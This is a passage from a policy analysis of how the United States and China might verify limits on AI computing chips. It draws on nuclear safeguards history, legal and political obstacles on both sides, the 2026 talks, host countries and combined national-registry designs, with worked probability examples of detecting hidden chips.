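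President Johnson announced the American offer in December 1967, partly to answer the German and Japanese complaint that only their industries would have to face inspection. The agreement took effect in 1980. The United States lists hundreds of eligible plants, leaving out anything with direct significance for national security, and the agency selects a few to inspect. Under its 1988 agreement, China decides what goes on its list, and the agency has inspected a handful of plants there, including an enrichment plant with Russian equipment. Both governments can remove plants from their lists. Each year the agency reports that the material in the selected plants stayed in peaceful use or that the state withdrew it under the terms of the agreement.

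The agency therefore has no duty to find out whether an American or Chinese declaration is complete. Either country can make plutonium for bombs in the plant next door without breaking its agreement. The decades of evidence on national accounting come from countries that had already agreed not to build nuclear weapons, while the two governments that matter most for AI have no experience of national accounting as a binding obligation. If they insisted on similar terms for chips, the agreement would verify almost nothing, because each would choose which data centres the other could see and could remove any of them at will.

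Voluntary reporting has also proved easy to stop. In 1997 nine countries, including the United States and China, agreed to publish their stocks of civil plutonium every year. China stopped sending its figures after 2017.

The United States has accepted binding inspections of its nuclear forces, first under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and then under the START treaties. China has never accepted limits on its nuclear forces, so foreign inspectors have had no such limits to verify there.

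### What holds Washington back

An American data centre is usually private property, and the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects its owner from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with an Idaho plumbing and electrical contractor who had turned away a workplace-safety inspector without a warrant. But it held that officials could get a warrant without evidence of wrongdoing if they showed that they had chosen the business under a neutral inspection plan. Random checks of registered chips would fit that rule well. Congress could try to avoid the need for warrants by treating data centres as a "closely regulated" industry, but in 2015 the court listed only four such industries: alcohol, firearms, mining and car scrapyards.

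Congress has fitted foreign inspectors into this system before. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, and Congress passed an implementing law in 1998. When an owner refuses a routine inspection, the government applies for an administrative warrant like the one in the Barlow's case. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause. An accusation from a foreign government might not persuade a judge, particularly if that government won't reveal its intelligence.

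The law also lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. Arms-control specialists warned that other countries could claim the same privileges. In an agreement on chips, a similar law would let the president bar Chinese inspectors from any American data centre. Chips that inspectors flagged for signs of tampering would have to be tested in an American laboratory, where Chinese specialists could at best watch.

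Company secrets have legal protection too. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can be property and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them. The 1998 law accordingly lets companies sue the US government over secrets lost through an inspection. A leaked chemical recipe might cost a company millions of dollars, but the file containing a frontier model could be worth billions, so a government lawyer would advise against any check that copied it.

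None of these obstacles to intrusive inspection prevents a domestic register, but politics has prevented one so far. Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to ChinaTechNews, and *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) quotes his view that "whoever wins AI wins". In the voluntary accord of September 2026, six companies promised him outside auditors, who could one day count chips as well. But the companies choose the auditors, and the accord gives no official the power to demand a count.

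Trump's position is not fixed. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules for AI, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports. But the Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research, quoted by CNA, thinks this has reduced Trump's room to keep promises. A formal treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement would not, but inspectors relying on one alone would still need a warrant or the owner's permission.

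### What holds Beijing back

China has a specific reason to distrust inspections that start from American intelligence. In the summer of 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited for weeks near the Gulf until Saudi and Chinese officials, with American advisers present, searched it at the Saudi port of Dammam. They found none of the chemicals. The United States refused China's demand for an apology.

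Soon afterwards, in the negotiations over the nuclear test ban, Chinese diplomats tried to stop governments from using national intelligence to justify an inspection. They also wanted each inspection to require approval by two-thirds of the treaty's executive council. They mostly failed to keep intelligence out, and they settled for an approval threshold of 30 votes out of 51. China signed the treaty in 1996 but, like the United States, has not ratified it.

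Chinese officials have long argued that openness favours the stronger side. A country with few missiles depends on an enemy not knowing where they are, so revealing their locations weakens it more than it would weaken a country with many. China could make the same argument about chips, because it has a small share of the world's computing power. It suspended arms-control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

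Despite that record, China has accepted hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1997 it also agreed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to limit forces within 100 kilometres of their shared borders, and the parties inspect each other. Both agreements impose the same duties on every member, and neither gives the United States a special role.

Chips controlled from abroad are a harder case. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a processor Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The agency pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, the idea behind the Chip Security Act. The next day *People's Daily* published a commentary questioning how China could trust the company. In August a social media account linked to the state broadcaster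 said the chip was neither advanced nor safe. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or remote off-switches. The Chinese authorities published no evidence of a backdoor, and they also had a commercial motive, since doubts about the H20 helped Huawei. Even so, a Chinese official would have found it hard to justify accepting an American-controlled location function after that.

China is much more comfortable with regulation by its own state. Companies already file algorithms and public AI services with the government, and in 2023 scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences drafted a model AI law that would require permits for a list of risky activities. Abroad, Beijing emphasises each country's right to govern its own AI. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation headquartered in Shanghai. A year later it announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly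 in the global South, according to Asia Times.

Chinese researchers have come closer to national accounting than their government has. In March 2024, scientists including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and the British-Canadian Geoffrey Hinton met in Beijing and issued a joint statement. It called for each country to register AI models and training runs above a certain size, so that its government could see the most advanced work within its borders. It also proposed making access to world markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules, but did not explain how anyone would check the registers. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has discussed AI, mostly its use in war, with the American think tank Brookings since 2019. None of this is official policy, but the statement gives Chinese officials a proposal that would leave the initial accounting to their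 own government.

### The talks from May to December 2026

When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, as a Chinese spokesman confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* discussed the "uncertain promise" of the channels announced there. A commentary from Fudan University noted that both countries' trade negotiators were handling the subject. It expected the talks to lean towards export controls and model governance, and did not include chip counting among the likely topics.

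In July, Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September, the first on AI between the two governments under Trump, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Chinese state media and commentators thought that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and that further controls would push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient, according to Asia Times.

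Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit. The American side proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent said that moving "from opaque to more transparency" was important for the two leading AI powers. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" and described them as part of consultations on economic and trade issues, as the Fudan commentary had anticipated.

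Both governments then announced the dialogue and the incident channel in nearly identical words, except that the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese text uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it set up. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

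Lonergan observes that the dialogue and the channel have no enforcement or verification mechanisms, and concludes that they are not arms control. She compares them with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Her description is fair, and it explains the lack of verification, since the governments had not promised to limit anything.

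The Shenzhen summit on 19 November added a promise of "joint guardrails" and an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The two are equally hard to check. Bessent announced the understanding on television, and VOA reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side had explained how it would work. A register of chips couldn't verify it in any case, because it concerns what officers do with a program's advice.

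The two governments had said that the next AI exchange would take place in or by November, but neither appears to have announced that it happened. Guo Shan told CNA that the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of safety talks, because Beijing sees a fight inside the American government and doesn't know whom to talk to.

Military contacts are going better. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States was seeking "strategic stability". But a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing revealed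 after the September summit, has moved slowly because American officials disagree about it. Rules for inspecting data centres would be far more contentious.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, soon after the new Congress convenes. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that such measures are likely to be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing. If the bill passed, China would have less reason to admit foreigners to the factories whose output inspectors most need to count.

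### Countries that host other people's computers

Even if the United States and China agreed on all this, they would still need other governments to take part, because companies from both countries use data centres abroad. Under the model safeguards agreement, a state is responsible for peaceful nuclear material on its territory and for any under its control elsewhere. If chips were counted the same way, a chip in Malaysia that belongs to an American company and runs jobs for a Chinese customer could appear in two registers or, if each government left it to the other, in none. The parties would need a rule for such cases, and the simplest is for the host country to report the chip and the owner's government to confirm the entry.

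Some hosts have started to build the necessary controls. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit and thirty days' notice to export or transship advanced American AI chips. The rule gives its government a record of declared shipments out of the country, but not a list of the chips that remain.

A draft Saudi law of April 2025 would create "data embassies", data centres on Saudi soil in which another country's law applies. Estonia already has a data embassy in Luxembourg that holds copies of Estonian government records and has protections like those of a diplomatic mission. If large AI clusters acquired that status, the host government could not admit inspectors without the guest country's consent, and an agreement would have to make the guest country responsible for the chips inside.

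Hosts have their own complaint about unequal treatment. The Commerce Department's rule on remote access requires licences for shipping the chips it covers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but CNA reports that it exempts companies headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore wait for a licence that an American competitor in Malaysia doesn't need. Trump also wants to keep American companies from building abroad at all. India TV News' *'China will take all of them'* reports that he threatened them with "a tremendous tax" if they did, gave no details, and admitted he had not yet told his own officials.

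Singapore or Brazil might reasonably object to admitting inspectors to enforce a bargain between the United States and China when neither is opening its own data centres. An agreement that gave host countries a vote in the inspectorate and applied the same rules in Virginia and Inner Mongolia would meet this objection. The American export rules do not, because they subject other countries to checks that the United States does not accept.

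### What each government could sign now

The United States could most easily accept checks on chips outside its borders, and it is already imposing some. It could set up a domestic register without constitutional difficulty, though the current president shows no interest in one. It would not accept resident inspectors from China or any mechanism that let Beijing slow American chips.

China could accept a register kept by its own agencies if the United States kept one too. It might allow occasional visits to declared sites under managed access, since it already accepts similar visits under the Chemical Weapons Convention. After the H20 affair, it would not accept American-held keys, and it is very unlikely to accept foreign inspectors in Huawei's supply chain while Washington is trying to cut off the company's supply of equipment.

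The version both governments would accept is therefore a weak form of national accounting. Each would declare its largest data centres, and the other would compare the list with satellite images and perhaps visit a few sites by invitation. The declarations would reveal little new information, because Epoch AI already publishes details of many large sites, but they would also do little to expose hidden chips.

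This estimate could be too pessimistic, because positions on inspection have changed before. The Soviet Union objected to the American plan of 1946 and resisted intrusive inspection for the next four decades. In December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year to support a ban on all nuclear tests. The Americans reduced their demand to seven, but the two sides never agreed on a number. In 1963 they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and left underground tests legal.

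Mikhail Gorbachev reversed the policy within about two years. In the summer of 1986 he let American scientists from a private environmental group set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. That September in Stockholm, the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of military exercises with no right of refusal, and in August 1987 American officers inspected one near Minsk. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which provided for permanent inspectors at factory gates, followed that December.

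As of 1984, Soviet officials had refused such inspections for about forty years, yet they later accepted them. The conditions behind that change are mostly absent in China today. By the time it agreed, the Soviet Union had roughly equalled the United States in nuclear weapons, so inspection no longer exposed it as the weaker side. Satellites had already revealed many of the things it once hid, and it had a new leader who wanted to cut military spending. China is far behind the United States in computing power, much of what it would have to show is invisible from space, and Xi has been in charge since 2012. In those respects, China's position is closer to the Soviet Union's in 1946 than in 1986.

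American positions have moved faster, at least in words. Trump went from dismissing fears about AI in September to announcing joint guardrails in November. A serious accident could move both governments further, and it would help to have a register ready by then. Until then, they could follow the example of the 1963 treaty and limit what they promise to what can be verified by checks they will accept. For AI, that would mean capping training runs at about 10²⁷ operations, a limit high enough that anyone trying to exceed it quickly would need a site that satellites would probably see.

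The Soviet case also suggests that Washington might reject inspections it had itself demanded. American negotiators had demanded the right to inspect any suspicious site in the Soviet Union at any time. When the Soviet side began to agree in 1987, the Americans dropped the demand, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right to enter American intelligence sites and private factories. If China ever accepted thorough inspection of its data centres, the United States would have to decide whether to let Chinese inspectors into its own.

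## Designs that use national registries without trusting them

In a combined design, each government keeps a register and uses it to police its own companies, while inspectors test the register against evidence that the government doesn't control. Neither government then has to take its rival's register on trust or station inspectors in every data hall. The IAEA moved in this direction after Iraq. Researchers have published several such designs for AI, which differ most in how much work they leave to governments.

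### The rule on independent evidence

A combined design needs a firm rule that no conclusion about a state may rest on that state's data alone. Suppose the other parties think there is a 10% chance that a government is hiding a large stock of chips, and its register then balances perfectly. A government that had left the stock out from the beginning would produce a balanced register just as an honest one would, so the estimate should stay at 10%.

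Now suppose that a satellite search, which would have found the stock half the time, finds nothing. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

Chance of a hidden stock = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5%

The search halves the estimate because a hidden stock would have made an empty result less likely.

Evidence is independent if the government under inspection could not have written or altered it, so the same document can be independent evidence about one country but not about another. Nvidia's sales records are good evidence about Malaysia but weak evidence about the United States, which can give Nvidia orders. Chinese inspectors checking the United States would do better with records from TSMC in Taiwan and from the memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, though Beijing might object that both places depend on American protection.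 American inspectors checking China have a harder task, because foreign records cover only the chips and memory that China imports.

If a government's own register shows a violation, the other parties can act on it even if they don't trust the register. But they need outside evidence to find out whether the government has declared everything.

### What the published designs leave to governments

Baker and colleagues would collect confidential declarations from the companies that own or use large clusters, which could take the form of a register of individual chips. Verifiers would check whether the declared jobs ran as described, whether they obeyed the rules, whether known clusters had unexplained spare capacity, and whether any clusters were hidden. They would draw on six layers of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network, sensors that measure power and similar signals,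 whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should provide enough evidence to answer all four questions, so that verifiers can rely on another if one fails.

The design assumes that a government might order the chip designer, the factory, the cloud company and its customers to collude, which rules out the usual approach in computer security of trusting at least one of them. Its layers vary in how well they would detect hidden clusters. Locks that stop a chip from working without permission would help only with chips that have them, and verifiers would still need other methods to find the factories and older clusters. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the scrapyard but would struggle to reconstruct the history of old ones. Finding chips that a government hid before the agreement began would therefore depend mostly on whistleblowers,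 interviews and spies, and Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three unclear.

Their whistleblower programme would make good use of a register, because staff could confidentially read some of what their employer had declared. An engineer who had worked in a hall of 10,000 chips would notice if the hall was missing from the list. Staff would also meet verifiers regularly in person, making them harder to silence. Frontier projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. Automation could reduce those numbers.

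The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues concentrates on proving what computers did without exposing secrets, and it describes two ways to do this. One uses confidential computing, the security feature that already lets some AI chips attest to the program they loaded. The other would add verified equipment to the data centre's network. In both, the operator would produce cryptographic commitments, which are short codes that fix the contents of a file without revealing them, and later send the files to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and inspected. A program there would check that the files matched the codes and that the work had followed the rules. Either method could demonstrate compliance by itself. Harack and colleagues think it may be possible to run both at once, so that a dishonest government would have to defeat two systems that rely on different hardware and keys.

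This scheme would check declared data centres, but governments would still have to look for undeclared ones. Harack and colleagues give national intelligence a crucial role in that search. They also consider whether verifiers should examine computing directly or rely on another institution, usually a domestic regulator. Verifiers tend to prefer the direct method because it gives them more reliable information, while the inspected country tends to prefer the indirect one because it protects its secrets. Harack and colleagues assume direct verification but don't recommend either method. They estimate that rules on data-centre computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

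For armed forces that want to keep their locations secret, the report suggests putting chips in a shipping container. After both sides inspected the container at a shared facility, its owner could move it anywhere, as long as it kept signalling that it hadn't been opened. A register could list such a container without an address. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative, partly because the signals might reveal the container's location.

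Robert Trager, who co-wrote that report, had earlier proposed a design that leaves much more to governments. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), written with colleagues, calls for an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies or models, based on whether each country had put international standards into its laws and was enforcing them. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries AI chips.

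Aviation already has a similar system, in which the US Federal Aviation Administration rates foreign regulators. It downgraded Mexico's in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add new services to the United States until it restored the rating in September 2023. This kind of pressure works on a regulator that is underfunded or careless, because evaluators can see staff shortages and unenforced rules. It works much less well on a government that enforces the rules on everyone except itself. Such a government could prosecute smugglers, keep an accurate register of private chips and still run a secret military cluster. Trager's proposal covers only civilian AI, so the military cluster would be outside its scope anyway.

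### The case against combining them

A critic could argue that a register makes a dishonest government look honest. Iraq benefited from years of inspections that found no diversion of declared material. If an inspectorate truthfully announced that it had found every chip on a country's register, ministers elsewhere might conclude that the country was keeping the agreement.

The IAEA deals with this by drawing two different conclusions. For a state with just the basic safeguards agreement, it concludes only that declared material stayed in peaceful use. It extends the conclusion to all of a state's nuclear material only where an Additional Protocol is in force and its analysts have found no sign of undeclared work. An AI inspectorate could do the same, publishing the broader conclusion only when it had independent grounds for it. Some politicians would still confuse the two, but opponents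 of the agreement would have a reason to correct them.

Good registers may also make inspectors less vigilant. Under paragraph 81(b) of the nuclear model agreement, a state with reliable accounts can receive fewer inspections, so a government planning to cheat has a strong reason to keep its visible accounts accurate. The parties could let reliable accounts reduce only the inspections that count declared chips. Inspectors would still spend the same amount of time each year looking for undeclared sites, regardless of the register's quality.

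Duplication is a weaker objection because checks can be small. Suppose a government has left 5% of its country's chips off the register, and those chips are as likely as any others to appear in a foreign supplier's records. The supplier could give inspectors 59 randomly chosen serial numbers instead of its whole customer list, and there would be a 95% chance that at least one was missing from the register.

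The objection that several layers may fail together is harder to answer. Suppose each of three layers would miss a hidden stock half the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it 12.5% of the time. If there is also a one-in-four chance that the government has found a single trick that defeats them all, the chance of a complete miss rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.125, or about 34%. Adding more layers with the same weakness could never bring it below 25%.

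The published designs have weaknesses of this kind. Whistleblowers, interviews and human spies can all fail if the government uses a small, loyal team. Both the Oxford report's technical routes depend on the neutral data centre and inspections of the hardware. Confidential computing also has a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions and the security hardware beneath them.

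Negotiators can reduce the problem by asking what a government would have to do to defeat each layer of verification. A government would need three different methods to defeat factory records in South Korea, satellite monitoring and reports from its own engineers. It could falsify its own register with one order, so the register should never count as a layer.

### Fifty thousand missing chips

A hypothetical case makes the designs easier to compare. A state owns 1,000,000 H100s, declares 950,000 and hides 50,000 in five sites of 10,000. Running together at peak speed, the hidden chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in under six hours and 10²⁷ in about seven and a half months. Foreign suppliers have records that trace 900,000 of the million chips to buyers in the country.

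*Registry with inspectors.* Inspectors compare the register with the data halls and find all 950,000 chips, so they get no evidence of the hidden ones, however long they continue. But the register makes the hidden stock harder to maintain. If 3% of the hidden chips fail each year, the government needs 1,500 replacements, and under a strict scrapping rule it cannot take them from declared sites without leaving a gap. Inspectors would need about 1,900 random checks to have a 95% chance of noticing a gap that small.

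In direct monitoring, inspectors look for each of the 900,000 chips on the suppliers' list. This takes months, because they have to visit every hall and follow up every claim that an owner resold or scrapped a chip. If the government chose the hidden chips without regard to the suppliers' records, about 45,000 of them are on the list and inspectors will not find them. If it hid only chips that suppliers could not trace, inspectors would find 950,000 chips, more than they expected, and would have no reason to suspect anything. They would still know that the factories they watched were sending no more chips to the hidden sites.

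*Chip controls.* H100s have no built-in function that would reveal the hidden sites. If all million chips needed a new licence every thirty days, the hidden ones would stop working within that time. By then they could have performed up to 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 13% of the highest proposed ceiling and 130 times the lowest. The issuer would see that some licences had not been renewed, which also happens when chips break, but would not learn where the chips were.

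A combined design requires the government to sign its register before it sees the suppliers' list. A computer can then compare the two on the same day and list the serial numbers of up to 45,000 chips that suppliers sold into the country and the government left out. The government has to show inspectors those chips or explain where they went.

This comparison also fails if the government hid only untraceable chips. That is easy for a state that makes its own chips, because it knows which ones have no foreign record. A state that buys through resellers may not know, and if it hid a batch of 500 traceable chips by mistake, they would show up in the comparison. Inspectors might at first take the mismatch for bad bookkeeping, since an honest register with errors in 0.1% of its entries would have about 1,000 wrong ones, so they would have to ask to see the chips.

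Foreign intelligence services would search for concealed sites under all four designs. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that nobody can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 H100s, but a search might still find some. If each of the five concealed sites had a 30% chance of discovery in a year, outsiders would have an 83% chance of finding at least one.

The response to finding chips in an undeclared building depends on the design. With chip controls alone, there are no inspectors to send. With a registry and inspectors, the agreement may not let inspectors enter a building that isn't on the list, which was the problem in Iraq. Under direct monitoring they can go in, but the government never claimed to have listed everything and can say that it was still collecting older chips. In the combined design, the government has already signed a statement that it has no other chips. Inspectors could also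 trace the chips in the building to the shipments they came from. If those shipments totalled 30,000 chips and 25,000 of them were missing from the register, inspectors would know that they had found only part of the stock.

### The same chips in fifty smaller sites

If the government spreads the 50,000 chips over fifty sites of 1,000, the registry with inspectors still produces no evidence. Comparing serial numbers works as well as before, and so would expiring licences, because both track chips, not buildings. The sites become harder to identify by satellite, since a 1-megawatt site has the cooling equipment of an ordinary commercial building.

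It also affects secrecy, in the opposite direction. A site with a tenth of the chips needs more than a tenth of the guards and technicians. The table assumes 60 staff at each large site and 15 at each small one, each with a 0.2% chance per year of telling a foreign government or an inspector. It also assumes a 30% chance per year that outsiders discover a large site, and a 0.5% chance for a small one.

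| Exposure within a year | Five sites of 10,000 | Fifty sites of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other outside searches | 83% | 22% |
| Someone on the staff | 45% | 78% |
| At least one of the two | 91% | 83% |

On these assumptions, splitting the chips helps the government only a little. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that whistleblower programmes could still work against a violation spread over many small clusters, because it would involve more accomplices. But the result depends heavily on staff loyalty. If each person's chance of talking is 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the chance of exposure in a year is still 84% for the five large sites but only 33% for the fifty small ones. Nobody has good data on how likely staff are to talk, but Iraq's experience supports the lower figure.

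The outside searches would be as likely to expose fifty small sites as five large ones if each small site had about a 3.5% chance of discovery a year. Koopmanschap and Barten think detection becomes much harder below 10,000 H100s, so the real chance is probably well under 3.5%.

Finding a small site would also be weaker evidence of government involvement than finding a large one. A secret hall with 10,000 chips needs a 10-megawatt power supply, so few people would believe that the authorities knew nothing about it. But a thousand chips in a warehouse could belong to a smuggler. A government with 50 such warehouses could close the one that was found, arrest its owner and take credit for enforcement while the other 49 kept running.

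### How the best use of a register changes with the parties

Rivals such as the United States and China have powerful intelligence services and little interest in how well the other side polices its companies. Each side's register is mainly a signed claim that the other's agencies can try to disprove. It can be short, covering only large sites, but each government should have to file before it learns what the other knows. They could use cryptographic commitments, with each sending the other a code computed from its register and the two exchanging registers only after both codes have arrived. Neither could change its entries undetected after reading the other's.

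The rivals would also have to decide who does the checking. Baker and colleagues note that a government may trust a third party more than its rival not to steal secrets, but that a third party lacks a major state's intelligence resources. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews.

When many small states are involved, the danger is that chips moved between them go untracked. Suppose a large state places its 50,000 hidden chips abroad through front companies, with 1,000 in each of fifty countries. No host has enough chips to cause concern, and some may not know who the real owner is. Few of them have satellites, and Baker and colleagues expect weaker states to rely on the intelligence of stronger ones, which is little help if the strong state is the one cheating. The registers are useful here mainly because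 they can be compared. If one country records an export of 1,000 chips and the supposed destination has no matching import, an international office can spot the discrepancy from the records alone.

The registers must be good enough to compare, so Trager's certification is more useful here than between rivals. Inspectors cannot visit every country every year, but they can visit a random selection. If three of sixty regulators are falsifying their records, visiting twenty countries gives a 71% chance of reaching at least one of them. Inspectors would still have to recognise the falsification. Countries that pass can keep buying chips, which gives an honest government a reason to fund its regulator.

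If the violators are private companies and the government wants to catch them, the register becomes the main tool of enforcement. The government's own officials can do most of the searching and prosecuting, so foreign inspectors can spend most of their time testing how well the regulator works. The inspectors could arrange with a willing company to leave twenty chips off its register entry and see how long officials take to notice.

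Inspectors would also need a way to tell a cooperative government from one that is only pretending. Baker and colleagues propose using reporting duties. A host government should usually notice a violation on its territory before foreigners do. If it promptly reports the company, the company is probably to blame, and if it stays silent, it may be involved. This presumption is sensible, but a government could exploit it by giving up one site to protect the rest. If officials hand over a smuggler's 1,000 chips, for example, inspectors should still compare the serial numbers with the suppliers' records and ask where the rest of each shipment went.
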